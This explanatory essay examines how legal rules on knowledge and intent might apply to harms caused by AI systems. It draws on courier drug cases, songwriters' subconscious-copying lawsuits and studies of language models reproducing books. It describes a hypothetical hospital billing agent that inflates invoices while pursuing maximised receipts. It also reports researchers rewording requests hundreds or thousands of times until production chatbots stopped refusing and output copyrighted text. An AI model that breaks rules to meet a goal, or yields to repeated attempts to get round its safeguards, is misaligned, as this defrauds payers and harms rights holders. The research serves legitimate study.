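# Knowledge and intent in judging harms caused by AI systems

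## What law and ethics mean by knowing and intending

In most legal systems, and in most everyday moral judgment, responsibility for a harm depends partly on the state of mind of the person who caused it. A driver who runs down a pedestrian on purpose has committed a serious crime, but one who causes the same injury after an unforeseeable heart attack may have done nothing wrong. Lawyers call the mental part of a crime *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", and many civil claims, in which one party sues another for compensation, also have mental requirements. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now send invoices, trade securities and negotiate. When one of them causes harm, a court applying a rule about knowledge or intent has to decide whose knowledge or intent counts.

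An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' analyses, describes a hypothetical case. A hospital short of money uses an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps without further instructions, to assign billing codes to treatments and invoice the government. The agent is told to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After some months, it starts entering codes that inflate the bills. Under US federal law, health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully". Nobody at the hospital knew the bills were inflated. At worst, some people there were careless, which is not enough for this crime.

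### The ladder of mental states

American lawyers usually classify mental states using the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, drafted it as a template for state criminal statutes. The code has four levels of fault and a narrow allowance for liability without fault. A courier who carries a package that contains drugs across a city can illustrate each of these.

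Intent, called "purpose" in the Code, is at the top. The courier who wants the drugs to reach the buyer because the two will split the profits intends the delivery, even though it is only a means to the money. Motive also matters little. The Third Circuit's *Mental States*, a chapter of model jury instructions from a US federal appeals court, separates what prompts a person to act from the state of mind in which the person acts. A courier who needs the money for a child's surgery still intends to deliver drugs.

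A courier with actual knowledge has looked inside the package, does not care who ends up with the contents, and wants only the usual fee. Knowing an existing fact, such as what is in the package, means being aware of it, while knowing a future result means being aware that it is "practically certain". Courts differ on where knowledge ends and intent begins. The Third Circuit's instructions count practical certainty as a form of intent, while the Code counts it only as knowledge.

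The reckless courier has not looked inside the package. A stranger is paying too much and there is no return address, so the courier wonders whether it contains drugs but pushes the thought aside. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. A surgeon who knowingly runs a substantial risk of killing a patient is not reckless if the operation is the patient's best chance, because the risk is justified.

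The negligent courier faces the same stranger and the same fee, but the thought never occurs to them. Their fault is failing to notice what a reasonable person would have noticed. This standard is objective because it depends on what a reasonable actor would have done or known, whatever this actor had in mind. Criminal negligence under the Code again requires a gross failure, while in civil law an ordinary lack of reasonable care is usually enough.

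Under strict liability, a person can be held liable regardless of what they knew or intended. Until 2021 the state of Washington had a drug law of this kind, which made possession a felony with up to five years in prison. After police arrested Shannon Blake in 2016, a jail officer found a small bag of methamphetamine in the coin pocket of her jeans. Blake testified that a friend had bought the jeans second-hand and given them to her two days before. The prosecution did not have to prove that she knew about the drugs. Blake could defend herself by proving that she didn't know, but the trial court found that she had failed to do so. The Washington Supreme Court in *State v. Blake* (2021) struck the law down as a violation of due process, noting that no other state had one like it. The judges gave the example of a letter carrier who could be convicted for unknowingly delivering a package of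 unprescribed Adderall. They accepted strict liability in other areas, where a legislature wants to put the burden of care on those best placed to avoid a harm.

These levels apply separately to each part of an offence. A courier can know that a box is in the van but be only reckless about its contents. Proof of a higher level satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and if a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. The defendant does not normally need to know the law. A courier who knows that a package holds cocaine but sincerely believes cocaine is legal still has the required knowledge. However, courts often read the word "willfully" in a statute as requiring awareness that the conduct was unlawful.

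Unlike intent, knowledge and recklessness, negligence and strict liability do not depend on what anyone was actually thinking. This makes them attractive to lawyers when a machine has performed the act, and the Mondaq article suggests that civil negligence claims are the likely first resort against the hospital.

### Reason to know, and choosing not to know

Some legal rules treat people as knowing what a reasonable person with the same information would have realised, even if they never realised it themselves. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, or "reason to know". Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Commercial Code*, that state's version of a model statute on business dealings, a person has "notice" of a fact if they actually know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time. Facts they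 learn later don't count towards what they had reason to know. A notification properly delivered to a place of business counts as received even if it is left unopened.

In a 1985 case cited in the Third Circuit's commentary, two men were willing to pay more than $1,000 to make sure that a $60 wood carving with cocaine inside reached Pittsburgh. A reasonable person who knew both amounts would have realised that the men were not paying for the carving. That would be enough for constructive knowledge, even if the courier never compared the amounts. But for the criminal charges, the jury had to find that this particular courier had deliberately ignored the likely truth, and the court held that the evidence supported that finding.

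That is wilful blindness, and the best-known American case on it, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976), also concerns a courier. Jewell testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar had asked him and a friend if they wanted to buy marijuana, and had offered $100 for driving a car across the border. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell said he had not known the drugs were there, but there was evidence that he knew of the compartment and chose not to look inside so that he could avoid responsibility if they were found. The court upheld his conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" many things they are less than certain about.

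The US Supreme Court in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) gave the doctrine its two-part test, in a dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a fryer made by the French company SEB. It worked from a unit sold in Hong Kong, which carried no US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if:

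1. the defendant subjectively believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. the defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". Eight justices thought both parts of that test were too weak, since a known risk may fall well short of a high probability and indifference involves no effort to stay ignorant. They ruled against Pentalpha anyway, because they could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to plead ignorance later. In the courier example, a courier who thinks the package might contain drugs and carries it anyway is reckless. A wilfully blind courier thinks it very probably contains drugs and also avoids finding out, for instance by stopping the sender from explaining what is inside.

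The amount of avoidance the second part requires is less settled than the numbered list suggests. The Code's provision has no such part; awareness of a high probability is enough unless the person actually believes the opposite. In a 2016 fraud case, the Third Circuit accepted purely psychological avoidance, in which a person cuts off normal curiosity by an effort of will, which involves little action.

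Anthony Kennedy dissented in both cases, first as a Ninth Circuit judge and thirty-five years later as a Supreme Court justice. In *Jewell* he imagined a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. Even if the child firmly intends to take it home without learning what is inside, he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. By 2011 the courts had largely met that objection with the first part of the test. Kennedy also questioned whether a lawyer who avoids finding out that a client is lying on the stand is morally as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He thought the answer might depend on the reasons for staying ignorant. Moral philosophers have no agreed answer either, and they disagree still more about people who did wrong with no suspicion at all.

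### Proving a state of mind, and attributing it to an employer

Jurors cannot observe what a defendant knew or intended, so they must infer it from evidence. The Third Circuit instructs them to consider what the defendant said, did and failed to do, along with all the surrounding circumstances. In one case, a man flew from Puerto Rico to Philadelphia with a small bag and collected two large suitcases that he had not checked in. The other evidence included phone records, a co-conspirator's account of doing the same thing that day, and expert testimony on how traffickers use couriers. Together, this was enough for a jury to find that he knew drugs were involved. Jurors may also infer that people intend the natural and probable consequences of what they knowingly do, if an ordinary person in the same situation would have foreseen them. Jurors are not required to draw this inference, and the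 judge must not present it as a presumption.

A finding about one person's mind or conduct can then count against somebody else, which lawyers call attribution. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, Open Casebook's selection from an influential summary of US law, gives the basic rule that employers are liable for torts (civil wrongs, such as injuring someone by careless driving) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. If the courier's van hits a cyclist on the delivery round, the cyclist can sue the courier company, however carefully it hired and trained its drivers.

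The law can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. Under West Virginia's code, an organisation has notice for a given transaction from the time the information reaches the person handling it, or from the time it would have reached that person if the organisation had kept reasonable routines for passing on important information. A courier firm can therefore have notice of a warning that its badly run post room failed to pass on. Whether a court may combine pieces of information that different employees held separately is a harder question.

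Attribution transfers an existing mental state or act from one party to another. A company's criminal liability, as the Mondaq article notes, depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and in the hospital case no employee had any. If the billing agent had no intent either, there is no intent to attribute to the hospital.

### How a language model acts

The agents run on language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces, for each word or fragment of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, potentially trillions of them according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers. In training, a program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word or fragment that actually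 comes next more probable. After many repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming problems, to make output that scores well more likely.

No one writes a rule into the AI system requiring billing codes to be accurate, as a programmer would in ordinary accounting software. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay cite a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are grown more than they are built.

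To use the finished model, someone gives it a prompt, which is text for it to continue. In a commercial product, one part of the prompt usually comes from the company and another from the user. The model produces a fragment, the software adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the reply is complete. The software normally picks each fragment partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

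A language model produces only text, so it can't submit an invoice on its own. Someone has to connect it to other software and explain in the prompt how to request an action, for instance by writing a command in a fixed format. When the model's output contains such a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is this loop, repeated for as long as the task takes.

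Many models also write out their working before they answer or act, such as a plan, a calculation, or a set of options and a choice among them. The model generates this text, called the chain of thought, fragment by fragment like the rest of its output. It seems valuable as evidence of a state of mind, since human defendants rarely record their thoughts as they act, but it can omit things that affected the action or include things that did not.

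### Where the knowledge might be

In the hospital case, the model, the companies that supplied it and the user each had different information, and had it at different times. The model had the treatment files in its input when it produced the wrong codes. The developer, which trained the model, may have learned from its own tests that the model sometimes reaches a target by forbidden means, long before this hospital installed anything. The deployer, which offers the model in a product or service, may be the same firm as the developer or a different one. Here the deployer built the billing service, and it may have seen complaints from other clients. The user is the person or organisation that gives the instructions, in this case the hospital, which set the goal of maximising receipts and could have noticed its income rising faster than its patient numbers.

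Courts can investigate what the companies and the user knew or intended by questioning people and reading emails. It is unclear what they would look for in the model. Its behaviour is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. An agent that fails to book a flight on one website will try another, much as a person who wanted to travel would, and the easiest way to predict its next step is often to ask what someone with that goal would do. Gervais and Nay tested agents for this kind of behaviour, including whether they keep pursuing an objective through a series of failures. They also describe two opposed reactions among lawyers. Some hold that a system without consciousness or mental states cannot have intentions, so responsibility must always lead back to a human being. Others would treat the most autonomous systems as the beginnings of a new kind of legal subject.

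Philosophers disagree about whether an AI model can have beliefs. Some think a belief is a state that carries information about the world and combines with goals to guide action, in which case a model might have them. Others think belief requires something more, perhaps consciousness or senses that connect words to things, and that fluent text is not evidence of either.

The usual evidence of knowledge does not help much with a language model. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing can produce the sentence "I knew the codes were wrong" because people write sentences like it, so its confessions and denials are weaker evidence than a person's. Researchers can read some information out of a model's internal activity, but it is disputed whether a model that carries the information that a code is wrong also knows that it is wrong. Inferring knowledge from conduct is less reliable too.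 Jurors can judge what an ordinary person in the courier's position would have realised, because they are ordinary people and can imagine being offered $1,000 to deliver a $60 carving. They have no comparable way of judging what a language model would have realised, or whether it realises anything.

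## Subconscious copying by people: the "My Sweet Lord" case

A court can sometimes hold a person liable without finding that they knew what they were doing. American judges have done this to songwriters since 1924, and the best-known example is George Harrison, formerly of the Beatles. Bright Tunes, which owned the copyright in the earlier hit "He's So Fine", sued him over his 1970 hit "My Sweet Lord". In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, Judge Owen (1976) found that Harrison had copied the older song without knowing it, and that he was still liable.

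### How Harrison wrote the song

Two short phrases make up most of "He's So Fine", which the Chiffons recorded in 1962. Motif A goes "sol-mi-re", and motif B goes "sol-la-do-la-do". The Chiffons sing motif A four times and then motif B four times. "My Sweet Lord" has motif A four times and motif B three times, with a different passage of about the same length in place of the fourth. The harmonies are identical. Neither motif was new, but all the experts agreed that the pattern was very unusual. Harrison's own expert, Harold Barlow, had never come across it in any other song.

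The songs also share a grace note, a quick ornamental note that a singer can leave out without losing the tune. It appears in the same place in both songs, in the second use of motif B, which becomes "sol-la-do-la-re-do".

Harrison testified that the song began in Copenhagen, where he left a backstage press conference and started alternating two guitar chords while singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna". Other members of his group joined in. About a week later they flew to London to record an album with Billy Preston, a gospel singer. Harrison did not play at the session but supervised the takes, going back and forth between the studio and the engineer's booth. Both motifs reached their final form there, and Harrison couldn't say who came up with which notes. Preston might have sung the grace note on every take, or only on one. When Harrison later recorded the song himself, he left the grace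 note out.

Judge Owen's conversation with Harrison about this fills forty pages of the transcript. Owen was convinced that neither Harrison nor Preston had been conscious of using "He's So Fine". He thought the composer had tried combinations of notes until one pleased him because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he had forgotten. Preston may have composed part of the tune, but Owen considered this immaterial. He found copying without identifying anyone who knew about it or deciding whose memory the tune had come from.

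### From access and similarity to copying

Someone who independently writes a tune that already exists does not infringe its copyright, so Bright Tunes had to prove that the tune came from its song. Witnesses to copying are rare, and plaintiffs usually prove it by inference:

1. The defendant had access to the earlier work, meaning that they heard it or had a reasonable opportunity to hear it.
2. The two works are similar in ways that copying explains better than coincidence or a common source.
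3. The defendant has no convincing evidence of having created the later work independently.

Access was easy to show in Harrison's case. "He's So Fine" had spent five weeks at number one in the United States, and on 1 June 1963 it was at number 12 in England while a Beatles song was at number one. Harrison remembered hearing it, and he acknowledged on the stand that the songs were substantially similar. The remaining explanation was independent creation. The judge believed his account of the sessions, but it had a gap at the point where the crucial notes appeared. The grace note made coincidence harder to believe, because two composers are much less likely to add the same optional ornament at the same point than to discover the same pleasing tune.

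This inference does not depend on awareness. The plaintiff must show a causal link between the songs, and a forgotten memory can supply that link as well as a conscious one. Despite Judge Owen's phrase about what the subconscious "knew", Harrison had no actual knowledge in the legal sense, because he was not aware of the copying. Owen did not find constructive knowledge either, since he never considered whether a reasonable songwriter would have recognised the tune. Harrison's liability was therefore strict with respect to his mental state.

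Judge Learned Hand had reached the same result half a century earlier in *Fred Fisher v. Dillingham* (1924), an opinion that Cronin reprints with a short commentary in an online collection of music disputes. Jerome Kern's "Ka-lu-a" had the same repeating accompaniment as "Dardanella", a recent hit. Hand was inclined to believe Kern's denial, partly because Kern was an established composer of light opera who had a reputation to lose and little to gain from stealing a bass line. But he could see no explanation other than copying for a similarity that amounted to identity. He concluded that Kern had "probably unconsciously" followed what he had often heard a short time before. It was no excuse that Kern's "memory has played him a trick", since liability for a tort seldom depends on the wrongdoer's purpose.

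Harrison's side argued on appeal that the "Dardanella" case was different because Kern had written his song soon after hearing "Dardanella", whereas about six years separated "He's So Fine" from "My Sweet Lord". They also cited a 1940 case in which the court had cleared a composer despite a close match, reasoning that only a few combinations of notes please the ear and simple themes are bound to recur. Pierce (1983), in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, rejected both arguments for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. The court found the similarity so striking that the six-year gap did not matter. It also noted that the earlier song in the 1940 case was obscure and had a trite theme, while "He's So Fine" was famous and had an unusual pattern.

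Harrison's lawyers also argued, more broadly, that copyright comes too close to patent law if composers are liable for tunes they sincerely believe are their own. A patent owner can sue someone who reinvents a machine without ever having heard of the original. Pierce replied that copyright still permits independent creation, and that intent had never been necessary for infringement. He added that allowing innocence as a defence would create serious problems of proof. A deliberate copier could claim to have forgotten the original, and the copyright owner would rarely be able to show otherwise.

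### Where awareness still counts

The copier's knowledge can still affect the consequences. Hand pointed out that unconscious copying might be a defence to a criminal charge because it would not be wilful, and American law still requires wilfulness for criminal infringement. In civil cases, a copyright owner can often choose statutory damages, which the court sets within fixed limits, instead of proving actual losses. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work. The court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and as little as $200 if the infringer neither knew nor had reason to know that they were infringing.

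Pierce also noted that innocence might be a factor in choosing a remedy. But an innocent infringer can still owe a lot if the infringing song made a lot of money. Harrison's damages came to $1,599,987. Kern had to pay only $250, the statutory minimum at the time, because Hand thought it absurd to suggest that Kern's accompaniment had cost "Dardanella" any sales.

The courts eventually reduced that sum because of the conduct of Allen Klein, who had been Harrison's business manager when the lawsuit began. After they parted ways, Klein negotiated with Bright Tunes without Harrison's knowledge, and in 1978 his company ABKCO bought the song and the legal claim for $587,000. The courts held that Klein had misused what he had learned about Harrison's finances as his manager. ABKCO had to turn over its purchase to Harrison for the price it had paid plus interest, with an adjustment for some foreign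 rights.

### When almost everyone has access

The evidence was much weaker in *Three Boys Music Corporation v. Michael Bolton* (Nelson, 2000). The Isley Brothers recorded "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" in 1964, and Michael Bolton had a hit in 1991 with a song of the same name. The Isley Brothers' song had never reached the top 100 and was not available on an album until after Bolton and his co-writer, Andrew Goldmark, had written theirs. Three experts on rhythm and blues, including the Motown songwriter Lamont Dozier, had never heard of it. Neither Bolton nor Goldmark admitted hearing it.

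The case for access rested mainly on the possibility that two teenagers in Connecticut who loved this kind of music might have heard the song on radio or television in 1966 and remembered it more than twenty years later. Bolton was a fan of the group, and Ronald Isley said Bolton had once told him, "I have all his stuff." Bolton produced a recording of the writing session to prove that he and Goldmark had created the song independently, but on it he asked whether they were writing a Marvin Gaye song. The trial judge thought a jury could infer that Bolton half recognised the tune and attributed it to the wrong singer.

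The jury found infringement, and the award came to $5.4 million. Nelson, writing for the Ninth Circuit, upheld the verdict but conceded that the judges might have reached a different conclusion about access. Cronin calls the opinion's tone "almost apologetic". Proof of access and similarity had created a presumption of copying, so the songwriters had to prove independent creation. It is hard to see what evidence could have satisfied this jury. The songwriters had a recording of the song being written, which is about the best evidence a composer can hope for, but it ended up helping the other side.

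Critics of the doctrine worry that popular music is now so widely available that plaintiffs can almost always show access. The Ninth Circuit partly agreed in *Michael Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a case about "Stairway to Heaven" and an earlier composition, "Taurus". The court observed that streaming might let a plaintiff establish access merely by showing that a work is available on demand. It abolished its "inverse ratio rule", under which strong evidence of access had lowered the amount of similarity a plaintiff needed to show. It also separated two questions that courts had often confused, whether the defendant copied at all and whether the copying was unlawful. Any telling resemblance can be evidence of copying, but the copying is unlawful only if the defendant took enough of the original, protected parts of the work.

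Led Zeppelin won. Jimmy Page, the band's guitarist, admitted owning an album that contained "Taurus" but denied knowing the piece. The jury found that he had had access to it, but that the original elements of the two compositions were not similar enough. So access does not automatically lead to liability. But if almost everyone has access to almost everything, proving access no longer helps to distinguish copiers from other composers. The outcome then depends almost entirely on similarity, which leaves very little defense for a composer who arrives at somebody else's distinctive pattern by chance.

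English courts ask for more evidence that the composer knew the earlier song. In *Francis Day & Hunter Ltd v Bron* (Willmer, Upjohn and Diplock, 1963), the older song was "In a Little Spanish Town", a 1926 tune that had stayed popular for decades. Peter de Angelis, who wrote a similar song called "Why" in 1959, admitted that he might have heard it when he was younger but denied consciously hearing it. The trial judge believed him. He thought an ordinary listener might suspect that one song had come from the other, but he refused to infer that de Angelis knew the older song well enough to have copied it unconsciously. The Court of Appeal agreed. Sipio, Cason and Müllensiefen report in their commentaries on the case that one judge found coincidence at least as likely as copying, because both composers had used such common musical devices. Another stressed that the law does not presume unconscious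 copying and that courts must infer it from the facts of each case.

England's High Court treated the 1963 decision as the leading case when it ruled on a dispute over Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You". Two songwriters, Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue, said that Sheeran had taken its repeated "Oh I" phrase from their song "Oh Why". Zacaroli (2022), in *Sheeran & Ors v Chokri & Ors*, explained that a claimant alleging subconscious copying must prove that the composer was familiar with the earlier work and that it caused the similarity. The burden of disproving copying can shift to the defendant when the alleged copying is deliberate, but not when it is subconscious. Showing that a song was online is not enough to prove familiarity, since people upload tens of thousands of new songs every day. Zacaroli found that Sheeran had never heard "Oh Why" and that the phrase, the first four notes of a very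 common scale, had obvious sources elsewhere in "Shape of You".

This seems a better rule for subconscious copying, because composers can't be expected to disprove the influence of a memory they don't know they have. But copiers who really have forgotten the original will escape liability more often when the owner cannot prove they knew it. Some songwriters would rather pay than risk an American jury trial. Sheeran and his co-writer John McDaid settled a US claim over another song, "Photograph", for $5.4 million and 35% of its publishing income. In the English case, nobody challenged McDaid's evidence that he had never heard the song that "Photograph" allegedly copied. Zacaroli did not decide whether Sheeran had copied it subconsciously, but he thought the similarities created a clear risk that a jury would find he had.

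### Experiments on unconscious plagiarism

Hand wrote in 1924 that "everything registers somewhere in our memories", but he had no experiments to support it. Psychologists call the mistake he had in mind cryptomnesia, in which someone takes a returning memory for a new idea. In *Cryptomnesia*, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy (1989) tested for it by having groups of four take turns naming examples of a category, such as musical instruments. Each participant then tried to recall their own answers and to produce new ones that nobody in the group had given. Participants were told not to repeat other people's answers, but they did in roughly 3 to 9 per cent of their responses, depending on the task.

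A common answer can also come up twice by chance, which makes it hard to tell how many of these repeats came from memory. Richard Marsh and Gordon Bower (1993) found the same kind of error when people searched for words in a letter puzzle with a computer partner. Later experiments used open-ended problems with more varied answers. Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks (1997) had groups brainstorm solutions to practical problems and come back later to suggest new ones. Participants again offered other people's ideas as new, but did so less often when the experimenters made them think carefully about where each idea had come from. Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect found in their experiments that people who had worked on improving someone else's idea were more likely to remember it later as their own.

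That last finding somewhat resembles the London session, where several musicians were changing the same tune and Harrison was choosing among the results. But the experiments used words and ideas, not melodies, and the delays were much shorter than six years. They make Owen's explanation plausible but don't show how likely it was to be true of Harrison. No one could check what he had heard and how often, though a developer may be able to do this for the texts in a language model's training data.

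### Was Harrison to blame?

Harrison's liability does not settle whether he did anything morally wrong. Some philosophers hold that people are to blame for an unwitting wrong only if it results from an earlier fault they committed knowingly. Michael Zimmerman argued for this in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen argued similarly in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003).

On this view, a songwriter who infringes unknowingly is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance. She may be, because she should have checked the tune and didn't. But if she didn't know she ought to check, that failure was also unwitting, and the same question arises about it. She is to blame only if this chain leads back to something she did while knowing it was wrong. Rosen concluded that we can rarely be confident anyone is to blame, because it is so hard to establish that a chain like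 this began with a knowing wrong.

Harrison is innocent on this view. Nothing in the court's findings suggests that he suspected a resemblance in 1970 and decided not to look into it. Bolton did ask whether he was copying Marvin Gaye, so the possibility had at least occurred to him, but he would be to blame only if he then skipped a check he knew he ought to make. After Bright Tunes sued in February 1971, Harrison could no longer say that nobody had pointed out the similarity. If he did anything blameworthy after that, it would be in how he responded to the claim, and it would not make the original copying blameworthy.

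George Sher argued in *Who Knew?* (2009) that people can be responsible for a wrong they did unknowingly, even if no earlier, knowing fault led to it. One of his examples is a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A problem there distracts her, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Most people would blame her, although she never decided to take the risk. For Sher, someone can be responsible for failing to notice a wrong if the failure falls below the standard that applies to them, given the evidence they had, and results from the attitudes and traits that make them who they are.

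One could make that case against Harrison. He was a professional musician who had heard the older song, and the resemblance was obvious enough that a group called the Belmonts later recorded "My Sweet Lord" with some of the words of "He's So Fine" mixed in as a joke. But the judge found that Preston must have known the older song just as well, and Preston hadn't noticed either. If two experienced musicians missed the resemblance, perhaps missing it was not such a serious lapse. The failure also may not reflect anything particular about Harrison, since ordinary people in a laboratory make similar mistakes within minutes.

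William FitzPatrick's *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) is mainly about people who don't know that what they are doing is wrong, but its test for when ignorance is blameworthy also works for ignorance of facts. Under this test, people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to do something about it and failed to do so because of a vice such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity. They can be to blame even if they didn't know at the time that they were falling short.

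Harrison could have played the song to a few people outside the group and asked whether it reminded them of anything. A precaution like this can work. After Sheeran and his co-writer Steven McCutcheon finished "Strip That Down", someone noticed that it sounded like Shaggy's "It Wasn't Me". Zacaroli recounts that they sent it to a musicologist, who advised them to get permission or change the song, and they got permission before its release. But they already knew about the resemblance when they took these steps. Whether Harrison should have checked for one depends on what careful songwriters did in 1970 and on why he didn't check, and Owen did not need to find out.

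The post *cryptomnesia yep you can infringe by accident* on the music blog Musicologize says that Harrison had nothing to feel guilty about if the verdict was correct, which seems right on the evidence in the case. The obligation to pay is easier to defend as a matter of property. Pierce quoted a leading treatise that compares innocent infringement to mistakenly taking someone's belongings, where honestly believing they are yours does not entitle you to keep them. The comparison works well for the money Harrison earned from another composer's tune, but less well for Kern, who had to pay $250 to a publisher that, in Hand's opinion, had lost nothing.

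## Language models that repeat their training text

Language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text nearly word for word. Nobody at the company that trained the model chooses these passages, and often nobody there knows the model can produce them. Under the rule that American courts applied to Harrison, that ignorance would be no defence, and the copyright owner would have an easier case than Bright Tunes had.

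Bright Tunes proved access with chart positions and Harrison's own recollection. With a model, access depends on whether the text was in the training data. Companies often keep this secret, but a lawsuit can force them to disclose it, and in some cases it is already known. Meta, for example, trained its Llama models on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. A company that trained a model on a novel would also struggle to argue that the model produced whole pages of it independently. A court could also avoid deciding whether a model knows anything.

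A court would still have to decide who did the copying. Harrison heard the old song, helped to write the new one and recorded it. With a language model, the developer chooses the training text, a deployer may run the service, and a user writes the prompt.

### Measuring memorisation

A model has memorised training text if it has stored the text so that it can generate it again nearly word for word. Nobody can read the text off the model's parameters, so researchers usually test for memorisation by extraction, which means getting the model to produce the text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains two precautions. The prompt must not reveal the text, since a chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without having memorised it. The match must also be long enough to rule out coincidence, usually at least 50 tokens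 (the words and fragments in a model's vocabulary), or about 37 English words.

In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens from a book, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. But models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a single attempt can fail by bad luck. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of success instead. The chance of generating the whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens:

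P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 0.986 per token, it is about 49%. Ordinary prose has many points where several words would fit, so the product is usually very small for a passage the model has not memorised.

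Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. To check that this was strict enough, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the models' training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to 0.1%. In one novel, the most probable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion. Judge Owen reasoned similarly about the grace note in "My Sweet Lord", but he had to rely on musicians' sense of what was unlikely rather than a calculated probability.

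When a model's output matches a book, the model did not necessarily learn the text from that book. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still generate a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those passages were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, and they appear all over the internet.

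A model that produces a passage with a probability of only 0.1% can still produce many copies, because many people use it. If users enter the same prompt 1,000 times, the chance that the passage appears at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a million users enter it, about 1,000 of them should receive the passage. But few users would happen to type the 50 tokens that come before a memorised passage, so the real number of copies depends heavily on what people ask for.

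### How much text researchers have extracted

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. They chose half of the books at random and the rest deliberately, including bestsellers and books by authors suing Meta. In each book they tested a passage starting every ten characters, or about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. About 91% of the Harry Potter book was in passages that the model would generate at least 1% of the time when given the preceding text, and 43% was in passages that it would generate at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, the figures were 0.38%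 and 0.12%.

These passages were short, and each test supplied the preceding text from the book. To see whether the model could produce a whole book, the team gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first line of *Harry Potter*, and had the software search for the most probable continuation instead of picking tokens at random. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. The team's only other input was a new chapter heading whenever the output stopped at the end of a chapter. The team describes this as an extreme case.

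Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the unaltered request, and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the same Harry Potter book. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team submitted altered versions of the request until one worked. Claude complied after 258 attempts and produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter, having produced 4.0%. The team tried eleven books that were still in copyright, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less.

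These numbers depend on what counts as a match. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper about models given extra training on a particular author's books, reported recovering up to 85–90% of books that were not part of the extra training. Cooper argues that its method could not support that figure. The researchers gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt, asked it 100 times to write the passage, and counted any run of five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. A book with 300 excerpts therefore gets 30,000 attempts, and the summaries can leak some of the original wording. The researchers also made no comparison with books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction.

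Cooper has a stake in this argument as a co-author of the two extraction studies above, which use a stricter standard. But the objection to five-word matches seems right, because a phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in many novels by chance. Cooper decided to publish the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper as evidence.

### What a developer has reason to know

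A developer has both the model and the training text, so it can calculate these probabilities before anyone uses the model. Running the model once over a passage gives the probability of every token in it, so the developer doesn't need to generate thousands of samples. Harrison had no comparable way of searching his memory for "He's So Fine".

A developer doesn't necessarily have reason to know what its model has memorised. Constructive knowledge depends on the information a person already has, and a developer that never ran the test doesn't have the results. It will know that large models memorise some of their training text, since developers often publish average rates, but those averages can be misleading. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the sampled passages from Books3, yet it could reproduce almost all of *1984*.

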